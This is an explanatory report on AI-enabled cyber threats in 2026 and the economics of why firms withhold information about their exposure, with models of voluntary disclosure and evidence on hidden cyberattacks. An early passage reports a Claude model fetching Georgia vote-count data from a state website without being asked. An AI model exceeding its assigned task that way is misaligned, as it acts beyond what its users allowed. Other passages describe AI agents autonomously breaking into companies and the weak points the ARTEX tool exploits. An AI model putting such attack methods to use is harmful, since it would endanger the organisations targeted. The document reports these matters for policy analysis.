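# Why firms withhold information about their exposure to AI-enabled threats, and how disclosure could be mandated

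## What is exposure to AI-enabled threats, and who needs to know about it?

An AI-enabled threat is a harm to a company that other people cause, or make worse, by using artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a criminal might send software agents to break into a company's network, or a fraudster might clone a chief executive's voice to get a payment released. A company's exposure is how likely it is to suffer such a harm and how much it would lose. Exposure exists before any harm occurs, and outsiders can rarely gauge it. Shareholders and customers do not see which forgotten servers a company still runs, which suppliers have access to its systems, or how long its staff would take to shut an intruder out. The company knows part of this but often has reasons not to disclose it.

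Harm caused by a company's own AI is separate from exposure to AI-enabled threats, though news reports often cover the two together. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed that a Claude model working on an internal statistics project had fetched vote-count data from a Georgia state website without being asked to. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) discusses this incident alongside attacks in which people used AI as a weapon. The remedies differ because a company can keep its own AI agent off the internet, as the security consultant Joseph Steinberg recommends for all AI testing, whereas a company under attack controls only its own defences. Many AI laws, and many studies of what companies write about AI, deal only with a company's own systems, but on some questions they are the closest evidence available.

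### Intrusion, fraud and the shared flaw

On 25 September 2026 a hacker set AI agents to break into more than 1,200 websites and left them to work on their own. (An agent is a language model that operates other software and takes many steps without a person directing each one.) Over the next few weeks the agents got into about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. The models cost the hacker about $5,000, according to Forlini (2026), *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, or roughly $4 for each site tried and $50 for each break-in. At these prices, a company gets little protection from being too small or uninteresting to be worth a skilled hacker's time. The public learned of the campaign because a security researcher had been watching the hacker for a couple of weeks, according to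 Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

*Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code did 80–90% of the tactical hacking work in an espionage campaign that led to confirmed breaches. Tools that can do this kind of work have since become easier to get. ARTEX, a free program published in July 2026 for authorised security testing, turns a goal in plain language into tasks for a team of AI agents. *FBI ARTEX Alert* (Todd, 2026) reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and state-backed groups were using ARTEX, and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access (control of the accounts that run a system) in under three hours.

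Deepfake payment fraud does not require breaking into a company's systems. A deepfake is AI-generated sound or video that imitates a real person, and the fraudster uses it to pose as someone whose instructions an employee would follow. In January 2024, fraudsters used a deepfake video call against the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. The public dataset *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists the case as confirmed, with the AI assisting a human. It also lists attempts from the same year in which attackers imitated the chief executives of LastPass, WPP, Ferrari and Wiz. A company's exposure to this kind of fraud depends mainly on whether one employee, convinced by one call, can send a large sum, and little on its software.

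The remaining kind of threat arises when many companies depend on the same thing. In October 2026 researchers working with AI models found two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that had been in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, for a decade. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. On 21 October governments in Europe took websites offline, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to repair theirs. Yet the mass break-ins many had feared had not appeared by 27 October, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). An AI model that thousands of companies rent from one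 developer could become a similar shared weakness.

### The wave of 2026

Security specialists call the month of PHP2Shell "Black October". The best overall account comes from Reuters, which surveyed 16 companies in incident response (investigating and containing break-ins), technology and insurance. Most described steep increases, many between 30% and 100% compared with a year earlier or the rest of 2026. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) lists the answers by firm, and some show how much the firms' experiences differed.

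| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | A fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Triple the figure of a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on a year earlier, with severe incidents level |
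| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier, with billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier |

These figures can't be combined into one rate. A call for help may turn out to be a false alarm, the firms measure against different periods, and each of them sells security services and so benefits when people are worried. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Reuters he was wary of the claim that AI-equipped hackers were overwhelming defenders, since only lower-level intrusions had spiked at his firm. A rise in intrusions seems well supported, but a rise in serious ones is less certain, even though hackers took some $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October.

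The shortage of help is easier to establish. On that same day Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims as it had turned away from January to June. The shortage affects companies' exposure because the loss from a break-in depends on how soon someone competent can contain it. A company with a retainer, a contract that reserves responders in advance, would have been better placed that day than an identical company without one. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on cyber incidents, urges them in *Thought for the week* to reconsider such contracts. Outsiders cannot easily learn which companies have signed one.

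*AI Hacking Incidents* takes a longer view. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 published cases since January 2023: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. Its compilers grade each case by the strength of the evidence that the attacker used AI:

- Confirmed (146 cases): the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence, such as the provider's own logs or recovered prompts.
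- Strong (110 cases): a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, for example code that looks machine-written.
- Suspected (33 cases): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own boast.

The compilers also record how much of the attack the AI carried out. It assisted a human in all 27 cases in 2024, but in 2026 it carried out attack work alone or semi-autonomously in 79 of 177 cases.

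The dataset includes only attacks that someone has written up, as its compilers acknowledge. If a company pays a fraudster's invoice and tells no one, there is no entry. Some of the growth since 2024 must also reflect growing interest in AI among the people who write the reports, and only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers. The entries don't measure damage either, because each one represents an operation, so a campaign like September's, which breached about 100 companies, counts once. MIT gives a similar caution about its timeline of severe AI incidents, which relies on voluntary submissions to a public database, so its sample is biased. The true number of attacks is very probably higher than 289, but the published record doesn't show by how much.

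### Exposure, incidents and three ways of telling

An incident occurs when a threat actually hits a company, whether or not the company has told anyone. In late October, for example, a great many organisations were exposed to the PHP flaws because they ran the affected software, but few were known victims. Reports of "exploitation" did not always mean that an attack had succeeded. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA counted attempts as well as successes when it listed the flaws as actively exploited, and that two security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims.

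Greig adds that it was unclear how many US federal government systems used PHP, and CISA had to urge organisations to make an inventory. A company can therefore be unaware of its own exposure. Much of that exposure is missing from public lists of software flaws. The FBI found that ARTEX does best against neglected systems such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps and old in-house tools, where it finds missing log-in checks and administrator passwords left in the code. These are the company's own mistakes, so no vendor will release a patch for them.

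They are also avoidable, so information about a company's exposure is useful. It would not be if AI made attackers irresistible, because every company would then be about equally exposed. In the intrusions that the FBI studied, security software on the machines blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that control a whole network. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks 2026) reports that Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said in September that the measures that would have stopped past attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months. He was speaking before Black October, and he expected the attacks to get worse. Still, if he is right, companies differ in exposure largely because some take ordinary precautions more diligently than others.

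A company can pass on what it knows in three ways, which the law treats differently. Disclosure means making information public, for instance in a securities filing. Reporting means giving it to an authority, which may keep it confidential. For example, the FBI has asked ARTEX victims to report unexplained connections to AI services and unusual bills for those services. Notification means telling the people or businesses whose data or systems the incident has affected. A company may be required to do all three after a single break-in, or may not be required to do any of them.

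Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally requires a company to file a public report, Form 8-K, within four business days of determining that a cyber incident is material. Hengesbaugh suggests that during a wave of attacks, incidents that would once have been considered material may no longer be.

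Systemic risk is the risk that one failure, or one weakness that many companies share, disables a large part of an industry or of the financial system. It can be high even when each company's own exposure looks modest, because the losses happen at the same time and fall partly on companies that did nothing wrong.

An attack on the software supplier ConnectWise shows, on a small scale, how a firm can be exposed through its supplier. From 15 October 2026, intruders whom Microsoft links to a Chinese state-aligned group used stolen credentials to sign in as ConnectWise applications. Customers had already approved those applications, so the intruders needed no user's password, and strong passwords gave customers no protection. This single compromise opened more than 2,250 customer accounts on Microsoft 365.

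### Who would use the information

Investors would use information about a company's exposure to price its shares and to press its managers to spend more on security. For that they need an estimate of likely losses, and perhaps a way to compare the company with its rivals, but they have little use for the name of a faulty program.

Customers would use this information to decide whom to trust with their data or money, and to protect their accounts after an incident. Business customers may also have their own notification duties. Hengesbaugh warns that if a supplier tells them only that something has happened and that nobody yet knows what data it involves, their legal deadlines can start before they have anything to act on. His advice is partly a defence lawyer's case for telling fewer people, but the problem he describes is real.

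Other firms' interest is more technical. Companies connected to ConnectWise needed to know which applications to switch off, and the FBI told them to keep those connections disabled until the supplier gave instructions for restoring them. Companies in the same industry would look for the same intruder in their own networks. Because attackers move in under three hours, such information loses much of its value within a day. A company buying another has more time but also wants to know what it would inherit, and Hengesbaugh recommends that buyers keep asking about recent incidents while a deal is under way.

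An insurer would set premiums by exposure and could make cover conditional on particular defences. It also needs to know which policyholders share a weakness, since a flaw like PHP2Shell could lead all of them to claim in the same week. It cannot estimate that risk from clients' revenue and past losses without also knowing what software they run.

Authorities can act on behalf of people who never see the information. In its September 2026 strategy, the FBI says it will use AI tools to decide which victims to warn first, map attackers' infrastructure and find patterns across cases, and it promises to share intelligence quickly. CISA can order federal agencies to repair a flaw by a fixed date. A regulator that collected exposure data from a whole industry could also notice that most of its companies depend on one supplier, which no single company's filing would reveal. The regulator would need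 far more detail than investors do, including a list of unrepaired systems, which would be just as useful to a hacker with $5,000 to spend.

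## If silence looks suspicious, why do firms stay silent?

Outsiders who cannot see a company's exposure can still draw conclusions from its silence. Since about 1980, economists have worked out how far those conclusions should go. They first showed that, under certain conditions, suspicion alone makes every company reveal what it knows, so no disclosure law is needed. Much of the later theory is about which of those conditions fail and what happens when they do.

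Suppose many companies are alike except in their exposure to AI-enabled threats. Each is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the more exposed a company is, the less it is worth. Managers want the highest share price they can get. Investors know the range but not where any one company falls in it, and they pay what they expect a company to be worth. If every company stays silent, they pay 50 for each.

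### How silence unravels

If investors price silent companies at 50, a company worth 80 loses 30 by keeping quiet, so it publishes proof of its value, such as an outside auditor's report on its defences. Every other company worth more than 50 does the same. Investors then infer that the companies still silent are worth between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, and lower their price to 25. A company worth 40 gained from silence at a price of 50 but loses from it at 25, so it discloses too, as does every other company worth more than 25. The price of silent companies falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on towards 0. Eventually every company has disclosed, except perhaps one worth nothing, which gains nothing by disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling.

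Managers and investors can reason through these steps in advance, so the steps need not actually occur. The disclosure threshold, T, is the value below which a company prefers silence. If every company below T stayed silent, investors would value each one at the group's average, T/2. But a company worth just under T could get almost T by disclosing, which is more than T/2 whenever T is above 0. So no threshold above 0 can last. The result doesn't depend on values being evenly spread. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, Smith proves the general case from the fact that the average of all values below a ceiling is lower than the ceiling.

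Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman and a buyer, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns more the more he sells. He may report the data precisely, vaguely or not at all, but he cannot report anything false. Because he can always disclose everything, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. The buyer allows for the salesman's motives, so his opinion is right on average. Since it is never too low, it can never be too high either, and the buyer ends up with exactly the opinion the full facts would have given him. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", because he assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

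Vagueness doesn't help the salesman. If he says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. By the same logic, an investor who reads that a company "may experience cyberattacks" should assume the worst the sentence allows.

Hardly anyone who has read a few company filings will recognise this world, and Smith calls the unraveling result "non-descriptive". Its value is that it tells us where to look for the reasons for silence, because each of the following has to hold:

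- The company knows its own value, and investors know that it knows.
- It can prove what it discloses, and it cannot lie.
- Speaking costs it nothing.
- Investors notice silence and judge it as harshly as they should.
- Managers care about the current share price and nothing else.
- Nobody has to decide whether to gather the information in the first place.

Milgrom also worked out a case in which the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favourable fact he heard. A company that can tell investors only two facts about its security will likewise pick the best two, perhaps a certificate and a training programme. This does little harm if investors are as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer, but if they take the two facts for a fair sample, they will overrate the company's security.

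### What it costs to speak

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In the simplest version, which Smith sets out, a company worth x pays a fixed cost c to disclose, leaving it with x − c. A company at the threshold T must be indifferent between disclosing, which gives it T − c, and staying silent, which gives it T/2. Setting these equal gives T = 2c.

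If disclosure costs 10, companies worth less than 20, a fifth of the total, stay silent, and investors value each of them at 10. A company worth 15 would be left with 5 if it disclosed, so it does better by staying silent. Investors value the silent companies correctly on average because they know these are the least valuable ones, but they can't tell a company worth 2 from one worth 18. If the cost rises to 25, half of the companies stay silent, and at 50 or more, none disclose.

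The most distinctive drawback of disclosing exposure is that it helps attackers. A company that reveals a missing log-in check on its supplier portal tells intruders where to begin. Cheap automated attacks weaken this argument somewhat, because a hacker who can try every website for about $4 saves little money from a hint about one of them. Companies have a better reason to withhold facts that are harder to discover by probing, such as how long they take to notice an intruder or which employee can approve a large payment alone.

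Lawsuits are a second cost of disclosure. If a company admits a weakness and intruders later use it, customers and shareholders can quote the admission in court as evidence that the managers knew. But shareholders can also sue when managers withhold news, which gives firms a reason to disclose. Which effect is stronger depends on the law, and the model can't settle it.

A company that discloses its exposure also loses customers, but only part of this loss belongs in c. The company's low value already reflects the customers it would lose if every company's exposure were public. The extra cost of disclosing is the business that goes to rivals that stayed silent and may be no safer.

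Smith mentions a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, that it assumes disclosure costs every company the same. That assumption is surely wrong for exposure, because a company with few weak points gives attackers little help by describing them. Suppose instead that the cost falls steadily from 20 for the worst company to 0 for the best. The average cost is still 10, but the value above which companies disclose rises from 20 to about 29. A company worth 29 would pay about 14 to disclose, leaving it with roughly half of 29, which is what investors would pay for it if it stayed silent. The highest costs fall on the worst companies, which are the ones investors most need to hear from.

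Disclosing good news can also harm a company. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which an outsider can harm the company and is more likely to do so when the company's news is better. In some equilibria, the company discloses only moderate news and withholds both its best and its worst. Extortionists could be such outsiders. News that a company has plenty of cash and generous insurance against ransom demands would please investors, but it would also appeal to extortionists.

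Disclosure costs also change over time. Zhu notes in teaching slides on Verrecchia's paper that if the cost of disclosing news falls as the news ages, the threshold for disclosing it falls too, which may help explain why companies delay accounting news. A company might reasonably keep quiet about a flaw in March, repair it, and describe it in June, when it is of little use to an intruder. But disclosure could still lead to lawsuits in June, and by then the information has lost most of its usefulness to other companies facing the same intruder.

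How precisely a company can measure its exposure also matters. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that when disclosure has a fixed cost, more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosing, because withholding precise information looks worse. Estimates of exposure are very imprecise. A chief executive whose staff put next year's likely losses between nothing and a third of revenue can leave the estimate out of the annual report without arousing much suspicion.

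The cost model may also explain why companies as a group would resist disclosure. Investors pay 50 on average whether or not companies disclose, because disclosure only moves money between good and bad companies. With a cost of 10, the four fifths of companies that disclose each pay it, which leaves companies with 42 on average. If companies could make a binding promise before learning their own values, they would all promise never to disclose. Disclosure can still benefit society overall, since other companies may learn something useful from it.

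### Hiding among companies that do not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers may withhold news even when releasing it would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. Investors cannot be sure that the managers have any news. Some companies are silent because their managers have no information, so companies with bad news can hide among them.

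Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further. In the running example, let a share q of companies have no information about their own value and no means of proving that they have none. The other companies know their value, and those below T keep quiet. The silent group then consists of

- the companies that don't know, a share q, worth 50 on average, and
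- the companies hiding bad news, a share (1 − q) × T/100, worth T/2 on average.

Silence fetches the average value of the two groups together. At the threshold this average has to equal T, because a company worth exactly T must be indifferent. To keep the algebra short, write t for T/100. The condition is

t = [q/2 + (1 − q)t²/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

Multiply both sides by the denominator and collect the terms, and this becomes t² = q(1 − t)². Take the square root of both sides: t = √q × (1 − t). Solving for t and multiplying by 100 gives

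T = 100 × √q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of companies don't know their value, √q is 0.5 and the threshold is 33. The share of all companies that say nothing is √q, so even a small share of companies that don't know their value lets many others hide theirs.

| Companies that don't know | Threshold | Companies that are silent | Companies hiding bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 9% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 16% |
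| 25% | 33 | 50% | 25% |
| 49% | 41 | 70% | 21% |

When 1% of companies don't know their exposure, nine times as many know it but stay silent, because investors can't tell the two groups apart. The threshold stays below 50, the average company's value, however high q goes. Some silent companies are always hiding bad news, so investors value a silent company at less than the average.

With q at 25%, investors price the companies that really don't know their exposure at 33, although they are worth 50 on average. These companies would love to prove their ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that they can't, since a private auditor has no way to establish that a firm does not know something. A government is in a better position to establish this because it can compel people to testify under oath.

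AI makes it easier to hide in this way, because a victim often cannot tell whether its attacker used AI. The victim has its own logs and any code the intruder left behind, but the company that runs the model usually holds the best evidence of AI use, such as a record of the intruder's prompts. Almost half of the published cases in *AI Hacking Incidents* fall short of its "confirmed" grade, even though someone examined them closely enough to write them up. So when a company describes a break-in without mentioning AI, investors must allow that it may not know, and they can't distinguish it from a company that has recovered the prompts and kept quiet. Knowing who holds the evidence doesn't tell us how large q is.

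An investor would want to know if an intruder's software agents did most of the work at $50 a break-in, because the next attack is then likely to come sooner than if a skilled team had spent a month on the job. The method makes no difference to the loss already suffered.

Investors may later get evidence that a silent company was hiding something. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors learn bad news from another source and managers then show that matters are less bad than feared, the managers probably had the information all along. Suppose a company knows that it is worth 25 and stays quiet while investors value silent companies at 33. A security researcher then publishes a report on a hacking campaign, frightened investors cut that valuation to 15, and the company announces within the hour that its defences held up reasonably well. The speed of the announcement suggests that the company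 already had the facts.

The two explanations of silence also differ in what happens when threats grow. Suppose the range of values doubles, to 0–200, because the worst companies now stand to lose far more compared with the best. With a fixed cost of 10, the threshold remains 20, so the silent share falls from 20% to 10%. With doubt, the threshold doubles too, and half of the companies still stay silent. If a wave of attacks instead takes 20 off the value of every company and investors know it, the threshold also falls by 20, so the silent share doesn't change. Smith proves the equivalent result for values that follow a bell curve. A year like 2026 might therefore reduce silence caused by a fixed cost, if the cost doesn't grow too, but it wouldn't by itself reduce silence caused by doubt.

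In practice, both reasons for silence may apply to the same company. If disclosure has a cost of 10 and a quarter of companies don't know their exposure, the disclosure threshold in the example is 44, and 58% of companies stay silent.

### Readers who trust too much

In every version so far, investors judge silence correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do. In their laboratory game, a sender has private information and chooses whether to disclose it, and a receiver acts on the disclosure or the silence. They also asked senders what they thought receivers would do, and receivers what they believed about the information they hadn't seen.

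Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld closely tracked what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were correct on average, so withholding was a sound response to how receivers behaved. Receivers also acted in line with their stated beliefs, but those beliefs were mistaken, because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

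Suppose that a share s of readers trust a silent company and go on assuming it is worth 50, while the others correctly infer that silent companies are worth T/2 on average, where T is the threshold below which companies stay silent. If the price of a silent company is the weighted average of the two estimates, the threshold solves T = 50s + (1 − s)T/2, which gives T = 100s/(1 + s). If a quarter of readers are trusting, companies worth less than 20 stay silent, the same threshold as under a disclosure cost of 10. If half are trusting, the threshold is about 33.

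A stock market differs from a laboratory game because a few sceptics with enough money can push a price down whatever everyone else believes, so I expect s to be small there. A small business choosing a payroll service doesn't have this protection, because it decides alone and a naive customer's money counts for as much as a sceptic's. Investors and customers both lack feedback, since someone who trusts a silent company learns that this was a mistake only if an attack succeeds and the public hears about it, which in most years doesn't happen. Jin and colleagues found that people were too trusting when they lacked feedback, and that is the normal condition for exposure.

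Forcing companies to disclose does not remove the problem. *Complex Disclosure* describes an experiment in which senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose a complex report more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in interpreting it. The receivers may have missed the reason for the complexity or overestimated their ability to understand the report. A company required to describe its exposure could similarly obscure it with forty pages on its security governance.

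### Choosing not to look

We have assumed so far that a company either has information about its exposure or lacks it through no choice of its own. But a company has to investigate to learn how exposed it is. It can choose whether to hire specialists to attack its systems and list the weak points (a penetration test).

Suppose that companies are worth between 0 and 100, with an average of 50, and that no company knows its own value. A test that reveals it costs 5, and the law makes companies publish every result. Investors then know that a company without a published result isn't hiding one, so they pay 50 for it. A company that takes the test will also sell for 50 on average, but it will have only 45 after paying for the test. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, therefore won't test, and the law produces no information.

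Without the law, a company can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. While investors value a silent company at 50, the test has an even chance of a result above 50, which raises the price by 25 on average, and a bad result does no harm. The test is therefore worth 12.5, which is more than it costs. As companies begin to test, silence starts to look suspicious and the price of a silent company falls, so a good result becomes worth even more. If every company can buy the test for 5 and investors know this, every company takes it, and unraveling leads them to disclose their results.

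The papers behind this argument make different assumptions about the cost of testing. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite assumed in 1985 that tests are free, so firms always take them and disclose the result, even when they may keep it secret. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm faces a different cost of learning about its product's risks, and consumers cannot see that cost. Some firms find it too high and remain ignorant, and firms with bad results can stay silent and pass for ignorant ones, as in Dye's model. A firm will pay more to learn its risk if it may keep the answer secret, because it can conceal bad news and because consumers think worse of a firm that has nothing to report. In the running example, if a quarter of companies face a cost so high that they never test, a silent company fetches 33 and the test is worth about 22 to the others.

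In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose reduces the number of firms that test for risks. Some firms still test, because knowing the risk also helps them set their prices. Consumers see every result under the duty, but there are fewer results to see, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

Whether a company will test when it must publish the result depends on what it can do with that result. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing for sale. In the example above, the test gives only foreknowledge, because the company learns its value but cannot change it. Suppose half of the tests reveal a fault whose repair adds 20 to the company's value, after paying for the repair. The average gain is 10, twice the cost of the test, so the company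 tests even though it must publish the result. It would keep testing as long as the average gain exceeded the test's cost of 5. If the FBI's Jason Bilnoski is right that ordinary precautions will stop most of the coming attacks, tests of exposure will often be worth their cost.

Shavell concluded that sellers should have to disclose, and that leaving them free to keep quiet makes them gather too much information. That conclusion assumes that the seller captures the whole gain from what he learns and that, before any test, he knows no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop the second assumption. Their example is a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could tell her for certain, and she or a buyer could then repair the damage. If she must pass on the surveyor's report, she may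 prefer not to commission one, because without it her house still sells at the ordinary price for uninspected houses. Owners of sound houses pay for surveys they don't need, to set themselves apart.

A head of security who has complained for years about old servers is in the same position as the homeowner. Suppose untested companies sell for 40, and the managers privately expect a test to value theirs at 25. The test would cost 5 and lead to repairs worth 10, so the company would end up with about 30 if it had to publish the result. It therefore skips the test, keeping its price of 40 and its old servers. The duty to publish prevents a test that would benefit society.

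In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, a duty to disclose is still the better rule, because buyers don't make repairs when sellers keep bad news secret. But when the seller can make repairs before the sale, as a company can with its own systems, it may be better to let the seller keep quiet, since that encourages more inspections, which lead to repairs. They also examine a rule that requires sellers to disclose only after concluding the contract. This gives sellers a stronger incentive to investigate than full disclosure beforehand does, though a weaker one than letting them stay silent, and in some cases it works better than either.

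They also point out that a seller with a right to stay silent still has to disclose bad news if a buyer asks whether it investigated and found any, and the law requires a truthful answer. Large customers and insurers can ask this before they sign, but shareholders in a listed company rarely get the chance.

Polinsky and Shavell find that liability would change these incentives if firms had to compensate customers for all harm, however careful the firms were. Customers would then stop caring about risk, so firms would have no reason to hide it, but firms would still want to learn about it because they would pay for the harm. It is hard to see, though, how someone whose medical records are for sale would be fully compensated. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it fell short of a legal standard of care. Firms in the model meet that standard, so they never have to pay and behave as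 they would without any liability.

Companies choose whether to take a test and which kind to take. *Test Design* concludes that when sellers decide what information to generate, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. In the running example, if any company worth 20 or more can earn a certificate, investors learn from it only that the average holder is worth 60, and they can't tell a company worth 25 from one worth 95.

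### Where unraveling fails for AI-enabled threats

The assumption that most clearly fails is that companies know their own exposure and investors know they do. As the PHP flaws showed, an organisation may not even know which software it runs, and even a careful company's knowledge goes out of date quickly. A penetration test from June 2026 is of little use in judging the threat from an attacker who has had ARTEX since July, so each new tool leaves companies unsure of their exposure again. Some of this ignorance is deliberate, because a company can decide how hard to look. Investors cannot tell deliberate from honest ignorance, and both protect the companies that know their exposure and are hiding it.

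Disclosure costs are real, but they are easier to avoid when the information concerns exposure. A company could reveal that it has a contract with an incident-response firm, or that two people must approve every large payment, without helping an intruder much. If costs were the main obstacle, well-defended companies would routinely publish such facts, and investors would wonder about companies that didn't. Doubt better explains why investors mostly wouldn't wonder about them.

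For incidents, by contrast, costs are the likelier reason for silence, because a company that has received a ransom demand knows it has been hit, even if it can't establish whether the attacker used AI. Smith makes a similar distinction in general terms: costs are the likelier reason where managers clearly have the information, while Dye's model suits cases where outsiders can't tell whether they have it. Doubt can still combine with costs in an incident, since outsiders who have heard nothing don't know there is anything to ask about.

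Managers disclose bad news quite often, which is some evidence against all of these models. Smith cites an estimate by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues that companies issue more bad earnings forecasts than voluntary-disclosure models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if they hold bad news back, and either motive contradicts the models' assumption that they care only about today's price. I doubt that this evidence applies fully to exposure. Disappointing earnings come out within months whatever managers do, so managers gain little by hiding them and can lose a good deal. A company's exposure has no reporting date, and if no attacker finds the weak point, outsiders may never learn about it.

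## How often do firms hide cyberattacks?

The models of why firms stay silent predict that companies will conceal their worst news. This is hard to test for cyberattacks, because outsiders often have no way of learning about an attack unless the company tells them. Researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence, such as attacks that appear in one set of records but not in another, attacks that became public only when a customer or a hacker revealed them, and what security staff admit in surveys. These methods measure different things, so the results don't combine into one percentage.

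### Counting from overlapping lists

The most direct estimate is for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files or steal its data and demand payment. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many ransomware attacks hit Dutch businesses from 2019 to 2023. It combines police reports, data from incident-response companies, and the leak sites where ransomware gangs post material about their victims, then uses a method called capture-recapture to infer the number of unseen cases from the overlap between these lists.

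Suppose the police know of 60 attacks, response companies know of 50, and 20 attacks are on both lists. The police have heard of 20 of the response companies' 50 cases, or 40%. If they hear of the same share of all attacks, their 60 cases imply a total of 150. The two lists together contain only 90 attacks, so 60 are on neither. This works only if the lists are independent. If response companies urge their clients to call the police, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. A third list helps researchers correct for such links, but it reveals little about victims who pay at once and never appear on any list.

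According to Meurs's figures, reported in Computer Weekly, a large Dutch business has about a 1.3% chance of a ransomware attack each year, and a medium-sized one about 0.6%. Only 40% of the attacks on these companies come to light, and the share disclosed publicly is lower still, because some victims known to the police or response companies never spoke publicly. Small businesses suffer more attacks in total but are less likely to call the police or a response company, so the hidden share among them is probably higher.

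### Attacks that outsiders revealed

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, asked whether the attacks that companies hide are worse than the ones they disclose. They classified 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015 by how they became public. An attack counted as disclosed if the company announced it before outsiders found it, or at the same time. It counted as withheld if an outsider revealed it after the company had known about it for at least two days and said nothing. In the remaining cases, outsiders revealed the attack and the company called it immaterial or, in 30 cases, ignored the reports.

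| Group | Attacks | Share price after 3 trading days | Share price after 30 trading days | Severity (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% | 4.32 |
| Withheld | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% | 4.92 |
| Called immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% | 3.08 |

Relative to the whole market, share prices after a month had fallen about five times as much for withheld attacks as for disclosed ones, and only the fall for withheld attacks was statistically significant. Other measures also suggest that withheld attacks did more damage, but the evidence is weaker. A severity index, which a security company based on the type and number of records stolen, was only slightly higher for withheld attacks. The costs that companies later published came to 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies in the two groups gave a figure.

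Leaving out attacks they called immaterial, companies hid 47 of 190, or about a quarter. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the data include only the hidden attacks that an outsider found. Some of the 47 companies may have been drafting an announcement when a journalist or customer revealed the attack. But such cases can't explain the price gap, which persists when Amir and colleagues require 14, 21 or 30 days of silence, instead of two, to count an attack as hidden.

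The paper's abstract also contains a figure of 40%, which is easy to mistake for the share of attacks that companies hide. It is an estimate of how suspicious investors must be before managers would rather speak. The derivation follows Dye's model. A manager who announces an attack loses its cost, L, from the share price. A manager who stays silent loses only what investors already deduct for the chance of a hidden attack, which is the probability p that the company is hiding one, multiplied by H, the average cost of hidden attacks. At the disclosure threshold the two losses are equal:

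L = p × H, so p = L / H.

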